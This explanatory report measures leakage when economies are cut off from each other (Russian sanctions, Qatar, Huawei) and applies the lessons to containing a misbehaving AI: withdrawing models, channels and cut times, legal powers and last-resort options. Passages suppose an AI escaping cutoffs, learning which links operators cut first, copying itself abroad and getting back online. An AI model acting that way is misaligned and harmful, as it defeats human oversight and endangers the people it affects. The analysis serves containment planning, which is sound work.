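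A national cloud offers more protection against losing a foreign service than against a faulty foreign model. It is uncertain how long one could run without its foreign supplier. Amazon, which opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, says that staff there have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it. Most national operators depend more heavily on their foreign supplier. If they cut the connection during an incident, they would block the next bad update but also the supplier's repair.

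## How much leaked when economies were cut off from each other in a hurry?

Rerouting replaced about 6% of the Russian pipeline gas that the European Union lost after 2021. For goods that sanctions barred from export to Russia, estimates of the share replaced run from under a tenth to about half, though for a few products, such as laptops, rerouting brought in more than direct trade had supplied. Governments made these cuts for political or security reasons, not in response to a loss of control over AI, but they are some of the best evidence of what happens when many ties are cut at short notice. Thousands of firms had reason to look for other routes, and goods usually leave records in both the sending and receiving countries, so economists can measure much of what got through.

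The deliberate cutting of a link between two organisations, sectors or countries is a *severance*. *Leakage* is the flow that continues afterwards, directly or by detours. The size of the detours gives a leakage rate:

**leakage rate = rise in indirect flow / fall in direct flow**

Suppose direct exports fall by 100 and exports through third countries rise by 25. Recorded leakage is then at most 25%, because some of the rise may have other causes, such as economic growth in the third countries. Unrecorded smuggling would make the true rate higher. The rate also excludes goods that can still legally be exported directly.

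### Export bans on Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and most of the EU's early sanctions were in place by mid-March. In *Trade Sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues combined data on the bans of 35 countries with Russian customs records. The bans eventually covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value.

In March 2022, Russia's monthly imports from the sanctioning countries fell from about $15 billion to just over $5 billion. Imports from the rest of the world also fell, from $12 billion to $8 billion, so at first nothing leaked. Imports from those other countries later rose to about $15 billion, $3 billion above the pre-war level. That gives a leakage rate of about 30%, but this figure includes goods that nobody had banned.

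Egorov and colleagues also compared banned with unbanned imports to separate the effect of the bans from the general disruption of the war. Imports of banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%, but total imports of the same products fell by only 27% through 2023. They conclude that rerouted trade made up for about half of the loss.

Half is probably too high an estimate of the leakage, because the 27% fall covers all imports of these products, including those from countries that never banned them. Banned imports made up at most about 45% of Russia's pre-war purchases of these products by value (36% of all imports out of more than 80%), so a 55% fall in them would lower the total by up to 25% even without rerouting. The 27% and 55% figures are averages over many products, so this arithmetic cannot give the true leakage rate either.

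The customs records show leakage because they list the country where each item was made as well as the one that shipped it. Shipments of banned products to Russia from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by 138%, and about two-thirds of the increase was goods made in the sanctioning countries.

The bans hurt Russian industry even though some goods still arrived by indirect routes. Firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue, and their suppliers and customers also sold less.

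### The detour through Central Asia and the Caucasus

Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them with few checks. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, measured how much Western trade took this route, known as the Eurasian roundabout. Their "substitution ratio" is another name for the leakage rate. From March to December in 2022 and 2023, exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, Britain and the United States to the three countries rose by about $5 billion.

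For the EU and Britain, extra exports to the three neighbours made up for less than 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. An updated version of the study, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), also puts the figure below 10%. The share varied widely by product and exceeded 50% for more than 450 product lines. Direct exports of cars with large engines fell by $606 million, while exports of these cars to the three neighbours rose by $274 million, or 45% of the fall. For laptops, the share was well over 100%.

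About half of the extra goods never reached the country named on their papers. A lorry could set off for the Kyrgyz Republic, enter Russia on the way and unload there, possibly without the Western exporter knowing. The economists found these shipments by comparing export records with import records. Before 2022, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic reported importing 89–110% of the vehicle parts that the EU and Britain reported sending them. In 2022 they reported importing 30%.

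New routes took two to four months to set up. In February 2023 the EU tried to close some of them by banning the transit through Russia of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The missing trade in these goods then shrank relative to other goods but did not end. Detours were also rarer for products that traders usually finance with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter, probably because banks on both sides have to check their customers.

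### Replacement or leak?

Counting all the trade that replaced the lost exports gives a higher estimate. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found that EU exports to Russia of goods with possible military uses fell by $20.2 billion in 2022. Exports from countries friendly to Russia offset about half of the EU's reduction that year and almost all of it in 2023. But these countries were also selling their own products, and Ito found only limited evidence that EU goods were passing through them. The Russian records used by Egorov and colleagues are better evidence on this point because they list where goods were made, and they suggest much more rerouting.

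It may matter little to Ukraine whether Russia gets European or Chinese chips, since either can guide a drone. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) found that Russia's imports of controlled battlefield goods had returned to nearly their pre-invasion level. According to Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost supply of a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of strategic ones. Russia had to pay more, with import prices rising by 15.7% in a single quarter of 2022.

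If a provider withdraws a faulty AI model, whether the fault leaks depends on how customers replace the model. A customer who moves to a rival's model leaves the fault behind unless both models share it, but a customer who reaches the same model through a reseller abroad brings the fault back.

Stricter enforcement later reduced the leak. Until January 2024, indirect exports of EU military-related goods to Russia ran at 13–24% of the pre-war average, according to a study by the German institute ifo reported in *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (De La Feld, 2026). They fell to 6% once the ban covered all 42 relevant categories and the EU worked harder to stop evasion. The summary of ifo's policy brief, *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026), gives 8% instead of 6% and adds that the bans had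 raised trade costs by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would.

Four places handled 85% of the indirect trade: Turkey (36%), mainland China (23%), Hong Kong (16%) and the United Arab Emirates (10%). Pressure on a few intermediaries can therefore reduce it substantially. But the improvement may not be permanent. According to IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*, some flows of high-priority goods through Central Asia grew in 2025. Newer estimates are less certain because detailed Russian customs data are missing from May 2024 onwards (Corisk and SITE, 2026).

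### Payments and reserves

On 2 March 2022 the EU decided to exclude seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. The exclusion took effect ten days later. The EU initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled payments for energy. SWIFT only carries messages, so an excluded bank could send its instructions another way or work through a bank that was still connected. Nobody seems to have published a leakage rate for this exclusion.

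During the same days, Western governments froze more than $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia kept its gold and yuan, but it could not reroute the frozen assets because Western institutions held them on their own books. *A game of cat and mouse*, a report from the Polish research centre OSW, judges financial restrictions the most effective sanctions so far.

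A provider has similar power over a hosted model, because it holds the weights and can refuse any request. But the protection is weaker for a model than for a bond, because an approved customer can resell the model's answers, as the proxy services that supply Claude to China do.

### Gas and oil

Russia made most of the cuts in its pipeline gas to Europe. Gazprom, the state gas company, stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022 after they refused to pay in roubles. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream, the main pipeline to Germany, in stages from June and stopped it at the end of August. Explosions wrecked most of the pipeline in September.

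Russian pipeline gas to the EU fell from roughly 135 billion cubic metres in 2021 to about 32 billion in 2024. Deliveries of Russian liquefied gas, which travels by tanker, rose by about 6 billion, offsetting about 6% of the drop (the leakage rate). American liquefied gas, more gas from Norway and lower consumption covered most of the gap. The cutoff was expensive for both sides. Gas peaked at more than €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, over ten times its usual price in earlier years, and EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to shield households and firms. In 2023 Gazprom made its first annual loss since 1999.

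A second cut came on 1 January 2025, when the agreement to carry Russian gas through Ukraine ended, stopping about 15 billion cubic metres a year. The flow through TurkStream, a Black Sea pipeline and the last one still bringing Russian gas to the EU, rose by a little over 1 billion, so less than 10% of the lost supply was rerouted. Pipeline gas is hard to reroute because it can go only where a pipe already exists. The EU has approved a ban on the remaining imports by the autumn of 2027.

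Oil travels by ship, and the result was quite different. In the fourth year of the war, Russia exported 6% more crude by volume than before the invasion, according to Kyiv Post's *Despite Drop in 2025, Russian Oil Exports Exceed Pre-War Volumes* (2026). Deliveries to India rose from 45,000 barrels a day in 2021 to 1.585 million in 2025, and Indian refiners sold some of the fuel they made from it to Europe (Veridica's *Sanctions, Shadow Trade and the Limits of Decoupling EU from Russia*). Once a refinery has mixed crude from several countries, it is hard to say how much of a tank of jet fuel is Russian. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on text from several other models, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

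### The blockade of Qatar

On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar. *The Qatari Sanctions Episode* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2020) describes how Qatar's only land border was closed and Qatari planes were barred from the four countries' airspace.

In early 2017, Qatar was importing about $410 million of goods a month from the four countries that cut it off, according to figures from MEES, an energy newsletter. Its total imports then fell by much more than that, so the leakage rate in the first two months was below zero. Global Trade Review's *Qatar's new normal* puts June's imports 38% below May's, and the monthly changes in Gulf Times' *Qatar imports rebound in August* imply that July's were at least $900 million lower than a year earlier. Goods from Europe and Asia had been reaching Qatar through the port of Jebel Ali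 in Dubai, so cutting off one neighbour also stopped trade with countries that had no part in the dispute.

By August, Qatar's imports were only 7.8% below a year earlier, a drop of about $200 million. New suppliers and routes had replaced the goods that used to come through Dubai and about half of the lost direct trade. Qatari officials had drawn up contingency plans after neighbouring countries withdrew their ambassadors for eight months in 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite blockade by Persian Gulf nations, tiny Qatar shows it knows how* (2018) reports that Qatar worked out new routes through Oman and India within two weeks.

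Money also left Qatar, with Moody's estimating an outflow of about $30 billion by mid-September. IMF (2017) staff found that the central bank and public-sector deposits had filled part of the gap at Qatar's banks. The blockading countries made an exception for their own benefit and let Qatari gas keep flowing through a pipeline to the Emirates. When the embargo ended in January 2021, MEES did not expect trade with the neighbours to recover quickly. Oman had taken over Dubai's role in re-exporting goods to Qatar.

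### Huawei and ZTE

In March 2020 an American law ordered small telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which the government considers a security risk. Companies had certified completion for 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, by 15 June 2026, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). They had completed 13 projects by the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

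A funding shortage caused much of the delay. The companies' approved costs were $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so in 2022 they received 39.5% of their approved sums (FCC). The rest arrived in 2025, with a deadline of 8 May 2026. In their latest updates, 35% of the companies reported trouble getting replacement equipment, and fewer cited a lack of workers, bad weather or slow permits. Most of those that missed the deadline got extensions. One larger company, Level 3, has until May 2027 but has funds for less than a third of its approved costs.

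A leakage rate doesn't apply here, because the equipment was already inside the networks when the government decided to cut the tie. A company can certify completion only after removing all the equipment, so the 73 unfinished projects don't mean that 58% of it is still running. The closest comparison is a faulty component that thousands of firms have built into their products. Removing equipment already in use is harder than banning new purchases because it takes money, workers and replacements.

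### Speed, leakage and cost compared

| Severance | Time to cut | Leakage after about a month | Leakage later | Main exemptions | Cost to the side that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's reserves, 2022 | Days | None known | None known | Some energy payments | Russia blocked foreign investors' assets in return |
| Russian banks and SWIFT, 2022 | Ten days | Not measured | Not measured | Banks that handled energy payments | Not measured |
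| Exports to Russia, 2022 | About three weeks for most early bans | None | Under 10% through three neighbours, up to half in all | Existing contracts, cheaper versions of luxury goods | About 1% of Russia's loss |
| Russian pipeline gas, 2022 | Four months | Not measured | About 6% | Customers who accepted Russia's payment terms | Gazprom's first annual loss since 1999 |
| Qatar, 2017 | One day | Below zero | About half of direct trade by the third month | Gas pipeline to the Emirates | Dubai lost re-export trade |
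| Huawei and ZTE, 2020 | Over six years, unfinished | Does not apply | Does not apply | Extra time for most late projects | $4.98 billion |

The 1% comes from a trade model in *On the Design of Effective Sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2026). In that model, Russia typically loses about 100 times as much as the countries imposing the bans.

Where anyone has measured leakage in the first month, there was none, so an early count would have made the export bans and the blockade look completely effective. The exemptions mostly protected what the side imposing the cutoff needed most, which was usually energy. A country that cut off a foreign AI provider would probably exempt its own hospitals, banks and power companies for the same reason, and these are the organisations that a runaway system could damage most.

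### A trickle of goods and a single copy

A leakage of 6% is a good result for a ban on weapons parts, because a factory needs a steady supply and Russia would be getting a small fraction of what it used to buy. A model's weights have to get through only once, so blocking 94% of attempts may achieve nothing. The trade figures are a better guide to cutting off a hosted model, because its users need access to it for every answer.

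People rerouted goods to Russia through the three neighbours for profit. Prices of goods going from those countries to Russia rose by about 70%, and in 2022 the extra Western trade was equivalent to 8–11% of GDP in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic. Leakage should be lower after a loss of control over AI, because few people would pay to stay connected to a system they knew was dangerous. But users may not believe the warning, or the fault may harm other people rather than them. Developers and students in China already pay resellers for access to Claude, and customers who suddenly lost a useful model would have a similar motive.

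An AI system could also look for ways around a cutoff itself, without a buyer or middleman. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July 2026, its agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Rerouting trade took months because people had to find suppliers, hire lorries and open bank accounts. Online, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. The export bans had a month without leakage, but in a digital network that period might last only hours.

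The 2014 dispute did no lasting harm and gave Qatar three years to prepare for the next one. An adversarial AI system could likewise learn from a short or partial disconnection which links its operators would cut first, and then arrange others.

Sanctions officials also had years to find and close the detours, and the fall from 13–24% to 6% shows that late enforcement was worthwhile. They could see where to act because a missing shipment leaves a gap between two countries' records, whereas copying a model leaves no such gap. A compliance adviser quoted in Daily Times' *Despite sanctions, Russia still gets hands on Western goods* said of physical goods, "One can imagine controlling the first re-export, but not the tenth." The tenth copy of a model works as well as the first, and whoever passes it on keeps their own copy.

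## Which links can be cut in hours, and which take years?

A company can cut off access to its own hosted model within hours. Links that run through thousands of separate owners, such as copies of an open-weight model, could take years to cut, and some copies would probably never disappear. Two American cases from 2026 show how long it takes to withdraw an AI model that people are using, though neither was a loss of control. In both, the people responsible cut off more than they had to because separating the risky uses from the harmless ones would have taken too long.

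### Fable 5: off in an evening, back in 19 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States, even Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order in a letter.

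The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the shutdown late the same evening, so it took less than seven hours.

The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had used to get the model to point out flaws in software. Anthropic complied with the order but thought it was disproportionate. In Anthropic's own tests, several older models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

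Customers still had Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. The withdrawal was most awkward for companies whose software moves to the newest model automatically, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. They had to search their tools for anything that called Fable 5, including alternative names for the model and automatic fallback rules. The firm also advised them to check whether a supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model on their behalf, and whether the substitute needed its own review before it handled customers' work.

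Nobody seems to have published an estimate of customers' losses. They were probably modest, because few companies could have come to depend on a model within three days. The partners who used Mythos 5 for defence lost a tool that Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding weaknesses. A group of American organisations got it back after the government approved their access two weeks later, on 26 June.

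The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds that Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to keep looking for security risks and to help write standards for later models.

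The withdrawal took an evening, but the return took 19 days. It would probably take longer after a real loss of control, because investigators would have to understand why the model had misbehaved, which is harder than blocking one known trick. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards, and investigators could use the same records to see what a misbehaving model had been doing.

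### How much of Claude the Pentagon removed

The Pentagon disputed Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted to be free to use Claude for anything lawful. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). A formal order on 6 March set a 180-day limit, which expired on 2 September.

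At the time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks. Estimates of how long it would take to remove varied widely. The estimates below come from Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) and a Reuters story in Air Force Times.

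| Estimate in March | Who gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on secure networks | Swapping one model for another |
| More than a month | The Pentagon's chief AI officer | Only starting the move |
| Months | An IT contractor | Recertifying systems that ran on Claude |
| 12 to 18 months | The head of RunSafe Security, a contractor | Certifying a new system in place of an old one |

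The result fell in between. On 10 September, 188 days after the formal order and eight days past its deadline, about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Emil Michael, the official who had led the talks with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this included all the work on Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, which had moved months earlier. Michael did not explain how he arrived at the 90% figure, and he had reason to present the move as a success. There seems to be no public confirmation that the remaining 10% moved on time.

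The estimate of minutes was probably right for the model itself. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks. Replacing what people had built around Claude took longer. Maven used prompts and automated tasks written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Developers lost agents they had made to sift large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching the data by hand in Excel. The figure of 12 to 18 months applied to replacing a whole system, and keeping Maven while changing the model inside it was evidently quicker.

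Some of the delay was deliberate. Air Force Times quotes people who were stalling because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and an official at a federal agency who was betting on a settlement before the deadline. The military also kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after blacklisting its maker. People who thought the model was dangerous would presumably have given it up faster, though the Pentagon's formal position was that it threatened national security.

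Removing Claude also brought a new risk. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that experienced users had learned where Claude tends to go wrong. They would keep checking for its mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Claude was still fairly easy to remove. Kahn described it as working more like a chatbot than an agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

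The courts then narrowed the ban. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the wider measures against Anthropic (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the judge left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld the exclusion of Claude from military systems (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

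The government therefore removed much less than it had announced in February, when Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. By April, according to MeriTalk, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for anything else, and civilian agencies could also keep using it. A company that did both Pentagon and other work might have removed Claude from one set of computers and kept it on another.

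### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

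Nobody has tried such a removal, so "years" is a forecast, made by politicians who are arguing for a ban. The Pentagon's experience gives it some support, because the Pentagon needed more than six months even as a single customer with a direct order, a deadline and several suppliers ready to step in. In the removal considered here, each company would have to find the model in its own products, including any it bought from others. A company that had trained the model further, as Cursor's maker did with Kimi, would have to repeat that training on a new base model and test the result.

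A company that uses an unmodified model through a standard connection could probably replace it within days, because it only has to change software. Telecoms firms had to buy and install new equipment to replace Huawei's, and most had not finished after six years. Replacing a model may take the last company years and the typical company far less time, but a dangerous model could still do harm wherever it has not been replaced.

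### What decides the speed

The number of parties that have to act makes the most difference. Suppose each holder of a faulty model has a 95% chance of removing it by a deadline, and that they act independently. Then

**chance that everyone has finished = 0.95 ^ number of holders**

The chance that every copy has been shut down is 95% with one holder, 60% with ten, and 0.6% with a hundred, where five copies would still be running on average. A common tool or a shared supplier would make the holders finish closer together, so the real chances could be higher. A few remaining copies matter less for a hosted model than for one whose files people can copy.

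Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 quickly because the weights had never left the servers of Anthropic and the cloud providers that sell its models. Once people have their own copies of a model, withdrawing it only stops new copies. Copies can be hard to find even inside a single company. OpenAI needed ten days in July to stop the last version of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

People give up a model more willingly when they have a substitute. Fable 5's users had Opus 4.8, and the Pentagon soon had models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. In a loss of control, though, a substitute from the same developer may have the same fault. Moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 made sense when the concern was one filter, but it would be risky if the concern were how Anthropic trains its models.

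Engineers can make a harmful cut almost as fast as a harmless one, but people will take much longer to order it. A cloud provider could probably disconnect a region within hours, but would hesitate because thousands of customers would lose service. A narrower cut would do less harm, but someone first has to work out whom to spare. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The appeals court in Washington accepted that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" to avoid examining every contractor's every use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Companies that keep a list of which systems use which model could make narrow cuts as quickly as broad ones.

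### The channels compared

The times below are measured from the decision to cut a link and don't include delays in detection. They are rough estimates based mostly on outages, cyberattacks, market shocks and sanctions, because there is so little evidence from losses of control over AI.

| Channel | Who has to act | Time to cut | What remains | What the cut costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that work together | Each agent's owner | Within hours for one owner, longer for several | Shared files, memories, stolen passwords | Unfinished work |
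| Hosted model | The provider and any clouds that resell it | Hours | Saved answers, and whatever agents have already done | Services without a substitute stop |
| Models built from an open-weight model | Everyone who holds a copy | Minutes to stop downloads from one site, months to years for copies in use | Copies that nobody has listed | Each builder has to retrain and retest |
| Training data from a model | The provider for new data, every buyer for old data | Hours for one account, perhaps never for data already sold | Collected text, and models trained on it | Little for the provider, retraining for the buyers |
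| Cloud provider | The provider | Almost at once for one account, probably hours for a region | Anything the system has copied elsewhere | Up to every customer in the region |
| Shared software | The registry or publisher, then every user | Minutes to hours to withdraw, days to months to clean up | Stolen credentials, private copies | Rebuilding machines, replacing passwords |
| Financial ties | Exchanges, lenders, central banks | Seconds to halt trading, no safe quick way to cut loans and deposits | Unpaid debts, sometimes for over ten years | Sound firms may fail |
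| Connections across borders | Governments and network operators | Hours to days | Files, resellers, satellite links | Ordinary business that uses the connection |

Seven of the eight channels can be cut in some way within a few hours, but this usually only stops further spread. People further along the chain have to clean up what has already got through, and they may not know there is anything to clean up. A system that can use several channels stays connected until someone cuts all of them, as OpenAI found in July.

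Faster cutoffs would not have helped much in the cases so far. OpenAI's detection lag in July was eight days by the shortest count. If the cutoff then takes seven hours, halving that time would shorten the whole episode by less than 2%, while halving the detection lag would shorten it by almost half.

### Who may order a cut

Providers can act fastest, because they need nobody's permission. Their contracts usually let them suspend a customer who breaks the rules or endangers the service, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for copying its models. But a provider can't shut down a model it has no access to. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" for the Pentagon's Claude. If that is right, only the Pentagon and its contractors could have stopped a Claude model that got out of control on the Pentagon's networks.

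The court's ruling puts providers in a more awkward position. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might one day make its software stop working, and two of the three judges held that the law covers this risk whatever the company's motives. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot rely on old versions forever. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. But a provider's ability to withdraw a model also makes a hosted model easier to contain than a downloaded one, and customers who insist on a copy their supplier cannot touch give up that safeguard.

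The US government's quickest tool was export control. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of these rules against a particular advanced AI model. The order required only a letter, which gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through an open legal process based on technical facts.

Export rules restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to shut down a model. The June order shut Fable 5 down everywhere only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. Once providers can do this, a similar order would leave the model running for most Americans, so it would not stop a model that was out of control.

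These rules also do not cover foreign models that American companies have already downloaded. The Commerce Department has a separate power over technology from countries it regards as adversaries. In June 2024 it used that power against the Russian security company Kaspersky, banning new sales after a month and software updates after about 100 days, but it did not make existing customers remove the program. For government work, purchasing rules like those used against Claude go further, which may be why the House chairs recommended that approach.

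The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it may open a structured dialogue with the provider first, so a withdrawal would more likely take weeks than hours. The Commission does not appear to have ordered one yet. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to an internal model like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

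All of these powers depend on a company obeying an order, and none would let one authority order every provider in every country to act at the same time. If a system had copied itself to rented computers in a dozen countries, investigators would need separate orders in each one, and cutting off every copy would take as long as the slowest country took to act.

### The last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined three options governments might have if a system had spread too far for any of these measures to work: shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and releasing other software to fight the AI. He found that all three might fail and might do enormous damage.

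The internet has no main switch because it consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, which constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Iran was able to cut off most of its people because the state controls the country's few links abroad, but a worldwide shutdown would require operators almost everywhere to cooperate or be forcibly disconnected. Attacking the domain name system instead would cut connections slowly and incompletely, because computers keep copies of its top-level records for up to two days, and a program that has saved the numeric addresses it needs can work without names.

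The shutdown would also harm everyone else. Iran has well under 1% of the world's economy, so scaling up its minister's estimate of $35 million a day puts the cost of a global shutdown at several billion dollars a day. The cost would probably be higher, because richer countries depend more on the internet than Iran does. Hospitals, payment systems, power companies and the people trying to coordinate the response would lose connections they use constantly.

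A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines far away. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A burst at that height has a direct line to about 3% of the Earth's surface, so reaching all of it would take more than 30 bursts even if the areas they covered didn't overlap. The real number would be much higher because the pulse weakens with distance. The explosions would also wreck the electricity supply of the countries below them, and any nuclear-armed country among them might mistake the first explosion for an attack.

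The third option is to attack the AI with software. One version would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another would be a second AI built to find and destroy the first. This might spare the power grid. But the software would have to break into millions of computers without their owners' consent, as a worm does, and an AI strong enough to beat the first one could be just as hard to control.

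Each of these options would be much harder to order than the withdrawal of one model, because governments would have to accept certain and immediate harm to their own citizens based on uncertain evidence about an AI. After a pulse or a power cut, copies in shielded data centres with their own generators might also keep running while the people looking for them had no working phones.
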